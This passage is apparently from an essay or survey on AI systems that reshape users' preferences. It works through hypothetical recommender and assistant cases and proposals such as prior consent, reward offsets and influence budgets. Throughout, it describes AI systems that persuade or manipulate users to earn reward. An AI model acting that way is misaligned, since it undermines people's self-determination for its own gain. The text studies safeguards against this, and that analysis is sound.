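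One way to stop it is to ask people before the influence begins. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns people about what a film contains before they watch it. If somebody had described policy S to Ruth while she had attitude *A*, she would have refused it.

To ask Ruth beforehand, the recommender has to predict how its recommendations will change her. No single video turns her against her friends, so there may be no obvious moment to ask. The assistant could also ask again whenever she refuses. If she had a one in ten chance of agreeing each time, independently of her other answers, ten requests would get at least one yes about 65% of the time. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks how people can preserve self-determination in relationships with AI that keep reshaping their preferences. After two years of such a relationship,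 even an answer given before the next change comes from someone whose preferences the AI has already helped to shape.

Alice first asks the assistant to ignore her later requests, but by the time she makes them she may have recovered, or decided that she was too anxious about food. If the assistant always follows her first request, it will never act on anything she learns afterwards.

If an independent party asked the question instead, the assistant would no longer control the wording and timing, and Ruth would have less reason to be polite. But this wouldn't undo any change the assistant had already made to her attitudes. Once she has attitude *B*, she will honestly tell any interviewer that she approves of the videos. The independent party therefore has to question her before she starts using the assistant.

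The developer can also limit what the assistant gains from Ruth's answer. Leaving the answer out of its score isn't enough, because her answer can still affect how many points it earns from her viewing. Suppose it can earn 10 points if she permits videos and 4 if she doesn't. Her permission is then worth 6 points, so subtracting 6 whenever she says yes would remove the incentive to persuade her. But if the developer has underestimated the benefit and it is really 7, the assistant still gains a point by persuading her.

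An AI may change people by accident even when it has no incentive to. Carroll and colleagues count such side effects as influence, and they doubt the assumption that side effects are generally less harmful than influence the AI has a direct incentive to exert. They cite Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, who tried to remove the direct incentive. Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender suggests that the assumption often fails.

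Together, these precautions would probably protect Ruth quite well. Someone with no stake in her answer would ask her once, before the assistant arrived, and the assistant's reward would not depend on what she said. The precautions would not help Leela, because they all preserve what she thought before the AI arrived.

### Formal work since 2024

More recent work mostly changes what the model includes instead of looking for another score. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds directly on the dynamic-reward model. It divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and tracks the person's beliefs separately. The AI still tries to improve the person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change them. Kanwal and Tran give formulas for four of these limits and describe a fifth more loosely, but they haven't tested any of the limits on people.

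One limit, called reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with what happened when she judges it by her final attitude. In the two-policy example, both N and S pass because Ruth is satisfied after either.

Another model gives the AI a budget for influence. Each step uses up an amount equal to the distance between the person's expected attitude and what it would have been under a baseline policy. A lasting shift of 3 units uses 3 units at every step, so a budget of 30 runs out after ten steps, whether the shift came from addiction or education. Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing a baseline to suit the setting, for example by comparing an AI tutor with a human one.

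The formula can also miss influence altogether because it uses expected attitudes. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to push Ruth 3 units towards videos or 3 units away from them. Her expected attitude doesn't change, so nothing counts against the budget. This would count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares the probabilities of all the attitudes she might end up with.

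The limit on false beliefs is more promising for separating Ruth from Leela. It forbids policies that are expected to increase the factual errors shaping a person's preferences. If Leela thinks women need less food than men because they work less hard, policy S corrects an error. If the videos turned Ruth against her friends by telling lies about them, the limit would forbid S for her. But the videos may be truthful and merely absorbing, and Leela may already know how much food she needs. Then the limit permits S for both women and leaves open whether to use it.

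Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction. They also leave the baseline, the budget and the measure of distance for others to choose. A developer therefore still has to make moral judgements, but the formulas make it clearer where they are needed.

Other work suggests that a system needs evidence about why an attitude changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift while a system is learning from them. The system should smooth out the shift if it is random, but follow the later answers if people are working out what they think. The answers alone may look much the same in both cases. Designers may also cause such shifts. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to influence people deliberately so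 that the preferences they state fit the assumptions of the algorithm that learns from them.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) moves further from scoring attitudes, arguing that satisfying preferences is a fragile standard when AI systems shape the preferences they observe. It argues that it also matters whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and have a say in governing the systems that structure their choices.

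These conditions could distinguish the two women's cases without comparing *A* with *B*. An observer could check whether Ruth can switch the videos off for a week, and whether there is food Leela could take without being punished. Someone still has to decide how much freedom is enough, much as Nussbaum has to defend her list of capabilities.
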